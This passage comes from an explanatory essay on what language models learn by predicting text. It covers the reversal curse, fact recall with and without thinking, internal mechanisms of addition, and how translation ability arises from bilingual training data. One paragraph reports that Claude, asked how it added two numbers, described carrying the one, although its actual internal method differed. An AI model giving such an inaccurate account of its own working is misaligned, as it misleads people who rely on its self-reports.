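|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, from description to name, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same text. Using larger models, changing the training settings, and adding facts about other people in both orders made no difference. The models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference but did not apply it to facts they learned in training.

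A weaker version of this appears with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 percent of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had produced and asked for the child, allowing ten attempts per pair. It named the child in 33 percent of cases. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it includes only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in one direction. GPT-4's post-training may also have discouraged it from giving information about private people. But base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

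In a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same effect in their invented biographies. Even when each person had five varied biographies with the full name in every sentence, models almost never identified the person from the facts. Mixing questions into the training data from the start didn't help either, though it had worked well for ordinary questions. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the facts before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time.

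These models are a better counterexample to the old argument than the one with a single fixed biography. A model trained on varied biographies can predict new ones of the same kind but still be unable to find the name from the facts, because the biographies all start with the name. So a model can predict one kind of text well and still fail completely on questions about it.

Berglund and colleagues point out that the failure is also a failure of prediction. People often state a fact in both orders, so "A is B" in one text makes "B is A" more likely to appear elsewhere, and a good predictor of text in general would give "B is A" a higher probability. One remedy is to train models on every text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, and their models answered reversed questions far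 better.

### Wikipedia facts and larger models

The invented biographies are limited as evidence about assistants, which learn from much more text, and more varied text. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data, but developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, so the researchers used each fact's original article to test whether a model had encoded it.

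One of their examples is the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. For each fact they used these tasks, and also multiple-choice versions of the questions:

| Task | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article, cut off just before the answer | Encoding |
| Question in context | The same passage, with its last sentence replaced by a question | Encoding |
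| Direct questions | Two wordings of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Knowledge |
| Reverse questions | Two wordings of "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" | Knowledge |

A model answered each task eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable responses were correct. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. They counted it as known only if the model passed all four questions.

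The standards differ because one tests whether a model has stored a fact and the other tests whether it knows the fact. A model that can complete a hard-to-guess fact in even one setting must have stored it. The encoding tasks exclude thinking because a model could use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored. Someone who knows where Oasis first played should be able to say so however the question is worded, and should also be able to name the band when given the place.

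This choice of standards affects the size of the gap. A model that passed every task 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent, even though questions were no harder for it than completions. Real results on the same fact aren't independent, so the actual effect will be smaller. When Calderon and colleagues counted only the direct questions, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, so it still failed on about a sixth of them.

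The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. Newer models have since replaced them and might do better.

A comparison of four models from Google's open Gemma 3 family suggests that size helps encoding more than recall. The share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 percent with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent with 27 billion. The share that a model encoded but couldn't recall without thinking grew to as much as 40 percent. This growth is partly expected, since only encoded facts can fall into that group, but it means that larger models encode many facts that smaller ones lack and still can't recall them without thinking.

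Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. This fits the results from the invented biographies, where a model could memorize a fact from a single description but often couldn't retrieve it. But popularity is only a rough measure of how often and in how many different ways the training text mentions a fact, so the Wikipedia results don't prove that the cause is the same.

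The wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so models trained on most of the web can apparently handle a reworded question. They still had trouble when the question was reversed or asked without the surrounding article.

### What thinking adds

When models trained to think did so, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking. They recalled at most about 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Even after thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11 or 12 percent of the facts.

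Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Naming the club where Oasis first played takes no calculation, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra tokens give the network more steps of computation, whatever the tokens are. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Using the sentence once helped less,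 so the length itself mattered. On the first set, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

This filler never did as well as real thinking, because the content matters too. When the model thinks about a factual question, it often writes down related facts or possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This produced most of the benefit of thinking. But the model sometimes invented the related facts, and when it did, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

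Writing something down first also helps with other uses of a stored fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give a person's full birth date in American order, with the year last, and still fail to give the year alone. They also trained models to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After 10,000 training examples, a model that answered immediately was right 75.9 percent of the time (guessing would get 50 percent). A model that first wrote down the month was right 94.2 percent of the time. The first model could recall the month almost perfectly when asked for it, and it had only twelve months to sort into odd and even.

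Models trained to reason don't always do so in the way that best helps them recall facts. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt helps them recall facts they would otherwise miss, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Training that rewards correct answers to factual questions can teach them to recall more.

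### Recognizing an answer without producing it

If a model fails on a reverse question, it may never have linked the two things in that direction, or it may have the link and fail to use it. Calderon and colleagues used their multiple-choice questions to try to tell which was happening. When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

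However, the multiple-choice results have another explanation. When "Oasis" is one of the choices, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned, and check that this matches the question. So it could choose correctly without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. This would also explain why thinking nearly closes the gap, since a model that writes down possible bands can check each one the same way. Under either explanation, the model has stored the fact but can't produce it directly from the reverse question.

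In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that some answers are even harder to bring out. They asked three open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. For every question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then used other questions to train a probe to judge from the model's internal numbers whether an answer was correct.

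In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count, which excluded questions where the model had given the correct answer in different words, was 7.2 percent. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one of the models, Gemma 2, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

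The ranking comes from the probe, and the model's own probabilities ranked these answers very low, so it is less clear that the model knows an answer it never gives. The probe also has an easier task, because it is given the right answer and only has to distinguish it from the wrong ones. Still, the probe learned nothing about these particular facts in its own training, so the information it used must have been somewhere in the network.

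Repeated attempts can't recover these answers. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the same method would have reached 32.0 percent. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the models have poor coverage of these answers.

In other cases, the model comes much closer to giving the correct answer. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for the capital of the state of Washington might answer "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. On one set of questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's most probable token matched the correct answer 17.2 percent of the time, and at least one of its five most probable tokens matched 57.9 percent of the time. These figures are generous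 because a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so that the hint was never the whole answer. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40 to 50 percent for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the hint corrected didn't shrink.

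The hint also narrows down the possible answers. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place might guess Paris if told that the city starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. They used questions where the correct token wasn't among the model's main candidates. The four models they tested continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of these questions. If the hint only narrowed the choice, the figure would be about 50 percent.

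The effect is clear but not large, so some of the corrections are probably good guesses. There is better evidence that many of the other corrected errors were failures of recall. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote out its reasoning and had 16 attempts, at least one attempt was right for 77 percent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors.

Giving this hint requires knowing the correct answer, so nobody can use it to improve a model's answers. Sok and colleagues had the same Llama model try 36 possible first characters and choose between the results, but its answers improved little because it usually chose the one with its original wrong start.

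### A low loss on which text?

Each of these failures would raise the loss on a dialog that contained the question. For example, the model trained 540 times on one fixed biography of Anya gives "Princeton" a probability close to 1 in that biography, so its loss there is close to zero. But if it has no link between her name and her birth city, it can do no better when a user asks where she was born than spread its probability evenly over the 200 cities in the data, for a loss of ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats.

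The same is true of a reversed question when the model gives the right name no more probability than a random one, and of the Volvo question, where the model gave the correct answer a probability near zero. A model with a low enough excess loss on dialogs that contain such questions can't fail this way often, because the e/f limit on the excess loss of the answer tokens still applies. So none of this evidence refutes the inference from predicting dialogs well to answering the questions in them.

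The evidence weakens the premise that training on enough text will produce a good enough predictor of dialogs. That premise requires models to answer questions using facts they learned from articles, which they do only some of the time. They do it well if the training text describes a subject in many ways and states its facts in both orders, or contains enough similar questions, but badly for facts that appear in only one place and one order. So a low loss on web pages or encyclopedia articles is weaker evidence that a model can answer questions about them than a low loss on dialogs would be.

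A wrong answer also becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks the fact. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia may still complete "The Australian parliament meets in" correctly. It may also answer the question correctly after thinking. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested got 10 to 20 percent of the facts wrong without thinking but right after thinking.

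## Does a model that predicts sums do arithmetic?

A model that correctly predicts where Oasis played their first gig must have stored the answer, because it can't work it out. It could predict the answer to 47 + 38 by either recalling it or calculating it, and the loss may not show which. So we need separate evidence for the premise that a model can't produce the right probabilities with less computation than doing the sum.

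### A table of every sum

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes the premise look false. If a conversation has a maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite. A machine could therefore store a sensible reply for every point in each one and pass the Turing test just by looking up replies.

Levesque answered in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) that nobody could build such a table, and used sums to show why. Someone who can't add could still return the correct total of any twenty 10-digit numbers by using a book that gives the total for every possible list. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A book with only 10²⁰ of the totals would almost never contain the list that somebody asked about.

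We can do the same count for a language model. Two 10-digit numbers make about 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ pairs. Levesque thought that a storage device of this size was just about possible, but it is far beyond any language model. A model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has room for about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. If it stored nothing except sums, a full table would need this much of the space:

| Digits in each number | Possible pairs | Share of the model's storage |
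|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | Less than a millionth |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 1% |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 140% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 27 billion times the total |

So a model of this size that gets most random 10-digit sums right must have some method more compact than a table. That method may not be the one children learn at school, and it may not work for every sum. The model could still look up 47 + 38 in a table, because a table of all the two-digit sums would take up almost no space.

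Levesque also asked what a method must do to count as addition. He described a pamphlet that contains a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. He argued that someone who memorizes the pamphlet can add, even if they have never heard of addition. The method counts as addition because it takes the numbers apart, looks up small sums and combines the results, and because it works for numbers of any length or would need only a trivial change to do so. The size of the table matters little, since a 100 × 100 table would let the person add two columns at a time.

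### From "three plus five" to a thousand digits

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. As one illustration, they had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any pure language model would fail too.

GPT-3 came out the same year. With some solved sums in its prompt, it got 100 percent of two-digit additions right, 80 percent of three-digit ones, about 25 percent of four-digit ones and about 9 percent of five-digit ones. This disproved the prediction about pure language models, but the fall in accuracy suggested that GPT-3 had no general method. It probably hadn't memorized the sums either. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers looked like failures to carry a one.

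In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues counted how often particular numbers appeared in the training text of several open models, including GPT-J. The models were better at arithmetic with common numbers. In some tests, accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers was more than 70 percentage points higher than on the least common tenth. This could mean the models had memorized answers, since the method taught in school works as well for 23 as for 24. It could also mean they had a real method that worked better on numbers that were more common in training. Later studies of GPT-J's internal workings support the second explanation, at least for small sums.

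Newer models can add much longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on random sums of up to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run a program. Most models made some mistakes at 20 digits.

By November 2026 the errors had become rare. In a comparison in *Sketchpad* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 of 220 problems correctly. The problems included sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Its only errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. Long sums require very high accuracy on every column. A model that got each column right 99.9 percent of the time would get a whole 1,000-digit sum right only 37 percent of the time.

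### Numbers on circles

Researchers study how a model adds small numbers by looking at its activations, the values it computes as it processes text. The model is a stack of layers. In each layer, parts called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and thousands of units called neurons compute new values from it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of them right, respectively. In all three, the activations for a number represent it as a point on several circles and along a line. On the circle with a period of 10, all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. The other main circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix.

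Addition then becomes rotation. On a circle with period T, the number *a* is at an angle of 360° × a/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles and ignoring full turns:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
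| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | It is 85 |

The activations contain the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. A network could combine them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For the circle with a period of 10, this gives (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) ≈ −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that models use the smaller circles to guard against small errors, even though the last row of the table seems to make those circles unnecessary. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a small error could turn 85 into 84 or 86. On the smallest circle, neighbors like 16 and 17 are on opposite sides.

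Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They ran it on one sum, then replaced its activations for the first number with the point on the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum, and the increase was 86 percent as large as when they copied in the full activations for the new number. Deleting the helix hurt the model's performance about as much as deleting everything the activations contained about the number.

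They also traced the stages of the calculation. Attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token of the prompt, neurons in the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and neurons in later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step where the network combines the two angles, so its use of the trigonometric identity is still a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happened in Llama than in the other two models.

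*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports much of this account. For example, when asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with a period of 12 and could have found the answer by moving six places around that circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying them from the months question into "6 + 8 =" tended to produce 14 (or, oddly, 114).

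The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of one layer, do the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups, each handling a circle with a different period. The model can also add correctly and still give the wrong answer. Some tests used questions about months that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63 percent of these tests, the copied activations showed that the model had the right sum (30 in this example) but had failed to turn it into a month.

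### A bag of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined some of the same models and concluded that they combine simple rules rather than using an algorithm or a table. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for each of the four basic operations, and that most of these neurons follow one of the rules. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but 158 gets the highest total score when all the rules are combined.

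Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still got some of the problems where the rule applied right because several rules support each answer. When the model made mistakes with all its neurons on, it was because the rules added less to the score of the correct answer, not because too few rules applied. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right.

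This account conflicts with the helix account less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers implements a partial rule, and it also responds to a position on the circle with a period of 2. Each of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found also handles part of the problem. The main disagreement is over whether to call such a collection of parts an algorithm. But Nikankin and colleagues also found many rules, such as those for ranges of results, that the circles alone don't describe well.

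All these studies use numbers that fit in a single token, which for Llama means up to about 1,000. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time would have to do something different.

### How Claude would add 47 and 38

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "near 92". The other finds the last digit from a memorized table, where 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95.

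Lindsey and colleagues didn't trace 47 + 38, but the same method would work like this, with an invented estimate:

1. The last digits are 7 and 8, so the sum ends in 5.
2. Something near 47 plus something near 38 is about 83.
3. The number closest to 83 that ends in 5 is 85.

This method never carries the one. The estimate already includes the extra ten, so it only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 79, the closest number ending in 5 would be 75, which is also the answer a child gets by forgetting to carry.

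When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude had learned to give this kind of explanation from its training text, where people explain such sums the same way. It had learned separately how to do the sum, using a method that no text describes.

The model also uses the table of last digits in text that isn't written as a sum. The part of the network that handles 6 + 9 is also active when the model reads tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. In one citation, the model must predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the part for 6 + 9 with the part for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

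This is some of the best evidence for the old argument. Predicting the year in the citation requires a sum, even though the text doesn't ask for one, and the model uses the same parts it uses for arithmetic questions. A memorized copy of "36 + 59 = 95" would not help it predict the year. But the evidence comes from a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced the paths in a simplified copy of the model before testing them on the original.

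### Why longer sums go wrong

Models usually write a sum from left to right, so they must determine whether there will be a carry from the right before writing any of the digits there. A rough estimate of the sum is good enough for two-digit numbers, but long numbers can require a very precise one.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, an open model, as it added three 10-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated a quantity that they call the carry potential:

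carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. Rounding it down gives the carry. In 47 + 38, the carry potential for the tens column is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1 and the tens digit is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

The model's activations varied smoothly with the carry potential, as if the network were estimating it instead of working out each carry in turn. Its mistakes were concentrated near whole numbers, where a slight error in the estimate changes the carry and makes the digit wrong by one. An estimate of 1.5 is safe, but consider these two sums:

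| Sum | Carry potential for the leftmost column | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 44,444 + 55,555 | 0.9999 | 99,999 |
| 44,445 + 55,555 | 1.0000 | 100,000 |

A model that relies on an estimate of the sum has to distinguish 0.9999 from 1 to write even the first digit correctly. Each extra digit can make the difference ten times smaller.

How models use carries in long sums is less clear. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read carries from the activations of another open model, Olmo 3. But when Dalton tried to swap a carry of 0 for a carry of 1 inside the model, one technique produced the expected answer in at most 12.5 percent of 64 cases, and another never did. The model may not use the carries that the probes found, or the interventions may have missed the places where it uses them.

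Networks can learn to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network, trained only on multiplication, that represented the carries in spaces placed before each digit of the answer. The paper argues that large models don't carry this way because their training data "never forced a systematic carry". This would make sense for a model trained on ordinary text, where most sums are short enough to get right from an estimate and the last digit.

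### One pass or written working

A model runs its layers once for every token it predicts. Llama 3.1 8B runs the same 32 layers whether the next token is a comma or the first digit of a long product. If the reply shows the working, the model runs its layers again for each token of that working, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones.

Take 347 × 28, and suppose that each number in the reply is a single token. With invented probabilities, the same model might predict a bare answer and a reply with working like this:

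| Reply | Probability of each number | Total loss on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 9,716 | 0.02 | 3.9 nats |
| 6,940 and 2,776, then 9,716 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.09 nats |

If the model writes its own working, it gets all three numbers right 91 percent of the time (0.97³). But it would be terrible at predicting the replies of people who give only the answer. Those people may have worked it out with a calculator or on paper, and that work never appears in the text.

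A large enough network could add numbers up to a given length in one pass by working out many carries in parallel, as computer processors do. But a real network has a limited size, and it has to learn the method in training.

Dalton measured how written working affects accuracy on sums of two, four and six digits. The same model received each sum twice, once with an instruction to give only the answer and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The final version of Olmo 3 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with written working. Two versions from earlier in its post-training showed no significant gain. Dalton also gave each version the working that the others had written, and all three did best with the final version's working. The earlier versions could already use good working, so the later training seems to have improved the working that the model writes.

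The 6.2 points are a rough estimate. They come from 291 problems on which the model finished both kinds of answer within 2,048 tokens, and the model often got stuck on six-digit sums. The difference between its gain and the earliest version's also wasn't statistically significant.

The effect is much larger for calculations that are harder to do in one pass. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very well on addition with or without extended reasoning. On multiplication and division, models without extended reasoning did very poorly, and models with it improved only when they could write many tokens, using 5,000 to 30,000 for a single calculation.

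Writing out the working helps a model only if each step is small enough to do in one pass. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained a very small model to write out its calculations. Training it in stages on digit-by-digit long division raised its accuracy on division by a single digit from 4.0 to 86.7 percent. Multiplication remained difficult because the format made the model add as many as nine numbers in one step, although it had calculated those numbers correctly. Its accuracy was zero on four-digit numbers, which it hadn't seen in training. So a model can learn to write out every step of a procedure without learning to apply it to longer numbers.

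### Is it the same problem?

A model that adds 47 and 38 in the way Lindsey and colleagues describe meets half of Levesque's definition. It takes the numbers apart, looks up a small sum and combines the results. It doesn't matter that no school teaches this method. Levesque points to a fast way of multiplying, discovered in the 1960s, that looks nothing like the school method but is still multiplication.

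Estimating the carry doesn't extend to arbitrarily long numbers. Someone who knows the school method can add the tenth column in the same way as the second. A model that estimates the carry needs a more precise estimate for each additional column, and at some point its estimates aren't good enough. So it is fair to say that such a model adds two-digit numbers, but not that it has learned addition in general.

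This weakens the old argument less than it might seem to. If nearly all the sums in a set of dialogs are short, predicting them well requires only a method that works for short sums, which the model has. Its errors on 10-digit sums, like failures of recall, would raise its loss on dialogs that contain such sums. But a low loss on short sums doesn't show that a model can do long ones. The premise that no method using less computation would work also has to be weakened. Predicting varied sums well does require some kind of calculation, but it can use less computation than the school method and be less reliable.

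Models that write out their working come closer to general addition, since they can split a long sum into easy pieces. No number of correct answers can prove that their method is fully general. As *Sketchpad* points out, each written step may depend on everything before it, so some cases always remain untested. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in 220 problems, but a person adding 1,000-digit numbers by hand would make mistakes too, and we would still say that the person can add.

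## Does predicting text teach a model to translate?

A model could look up 47 + 38 in a table, but a table of translations would be nearly useless because most sentences longer than a few words are new. Translating a sentence also tests a predictor more thoroughly than naming a capital city, since every word of the translation depends on the original sentence.

Suppose someone asks for the French version of an English sentence, and the reply is 20 tokens long. A model that knows both languages might have a loss of 0.5 nats per token on the reply (the losses here are invented). A model that knows French but can't read the English sentence can still tell which French words tend to follow which, so its loss might be 3 nats per token. The difference over the whole reply is 50 nats, compared with 4.5 nats for not knowing the capital of Australia in the earlier example.

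The answer tokens are also about half of this dialog, so f is 1/2 instead of the 1/40 in the dialogs about capitals. At an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, the average error in probability on the answer tokens is at most √(0.001/(2 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the capitals.

The loss can't fall to zero, because most sentences have several correct translations. "Le chat dort" can become "The cat sleeps" or "The cat is sleeping".

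This also makes translations hard to score. The usual automatic score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the words and short phrases in a translation also appear in a human translation, so a correct translation that uses different words gets a lower score.

### GPT-2's ten megabytes of French

GPT-2's ability to translate surprised its developers, Radford and colleagues, because they had removed non-English web pages from its training text. They ran a language detector on the remaining 40 gigabytes and found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Researchers who trained translation systems on text without paired translations typically used about 500 times as much French.

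Some of the French in GPT-2's training data came with a translation, because English pages quote French and explain it. One page quoted a man who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". Another quoted a Canadian politician's French sentence about lying and then translated it into English.

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with a list of English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version. The list ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign, and they took the first sentence GPT-2 produced by greedy decoding as the translation. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU on a standard test of translation into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 on translation into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated sentences.

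Radford and colleagues credited the better score to GPT-2's strong command of English. Bayes' rule shows why that helps:

P(English | French) ∝ P(English) × P(French | English)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the English sentence is in itself, which a model can learn without any French. If GPT-2 recognized only "chat" and "dort", its English could supply the article, the word order and the verb ending. For translation into French, the corresponding factor is P(French), and GPT-2 had only 10 megabytes from which to learn it.

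### Thirty million accidental translations

There are two explanations for how language models learn to translate. One is that they infer it from separate texts in each language. French writing about cats resembles English writing about cats, since both mention milk, mice and sleep. A model with limited capacity could save space by using one representation of cats for both languages. It could then translate by reading a sentence in one language and writing the same content in the other. The system that scored 33.5 shows that separate texts contain enough information for this, although its developers used training methods designed for translation.

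The other explanation is that the training text contains translations, which the model learns to predict like any other text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for unintentionally included translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

They used a program that labels the language of each word to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. A second program then matched sentences with the same meaning. They found translations in 0.34 percent of all passages, which yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs, with thousands for every language. The pairs were good enough to train a separate French-to-English system. Trained on 3.3 million of them, it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

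Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models from scratch and removed more and more of the foreign text, replacing it each time with other text. These are average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no sample translations in the prompt:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
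| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations from the training data lowered the smaller model's score by more than half, but the larger model's by only about 8 percent. With five sample translations in the prompt, the smaller model lost 5.9 BLEU and the larger one lost 3.0. So the larger model seems to have learned more of its translation ability from other text than the smaller one did.

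The larger model's score of 17.3 after training only on English is surprising, but some foreign text will have got through the filters, as it did with GPT-2. The model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that it relied partly on words that look alike in both languages.

The full PaLM could translate better than its results with the standard prompt indicated. That prompt labels sentences with the English names of the languages, such as "French:". Briakou and colleagues changed the labels to each language's own name, such as "Français:". For translation out of English, this raised the share of replies in the right language from 69 to 97 percent. Quality rose by about 14 points on a 100-point scale that compares characters instead of words. When the prompt included five sample translations, changing the labels made no difference. Many of PaLM's apparent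 failures to translate were therefore failures to predict that the next text would be in the other language.

### Taking the translations out

A newer paper, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), measures translation separately from other bilingual abilities. The researchers paired English with French, German and Spanish. For each pair, they trained four 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text that was half English and half the other language.

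The first model was trained on all the text. The second model's training text left out every document that contained both languages, about 2 percent of the total. The other two models were trained on the second model's text plus one kind of bilingual document each. One added parallel documents, which give the same content in both languages, such as dictionaries, Airbnb listings and theses with two abstracts. These made up 14 percent of the bilingual documents, or about 0.3 percent of all the text. The other added code-switching documents, which mix the languages without translating, such as forum posts with foreign phrases. These made up 72 percent of the bilingual documents.

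Shao and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of questions about passages. In XQuAD, the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in the other. In MLQA, only the question was in the other language.

| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD (% correct) | MLQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
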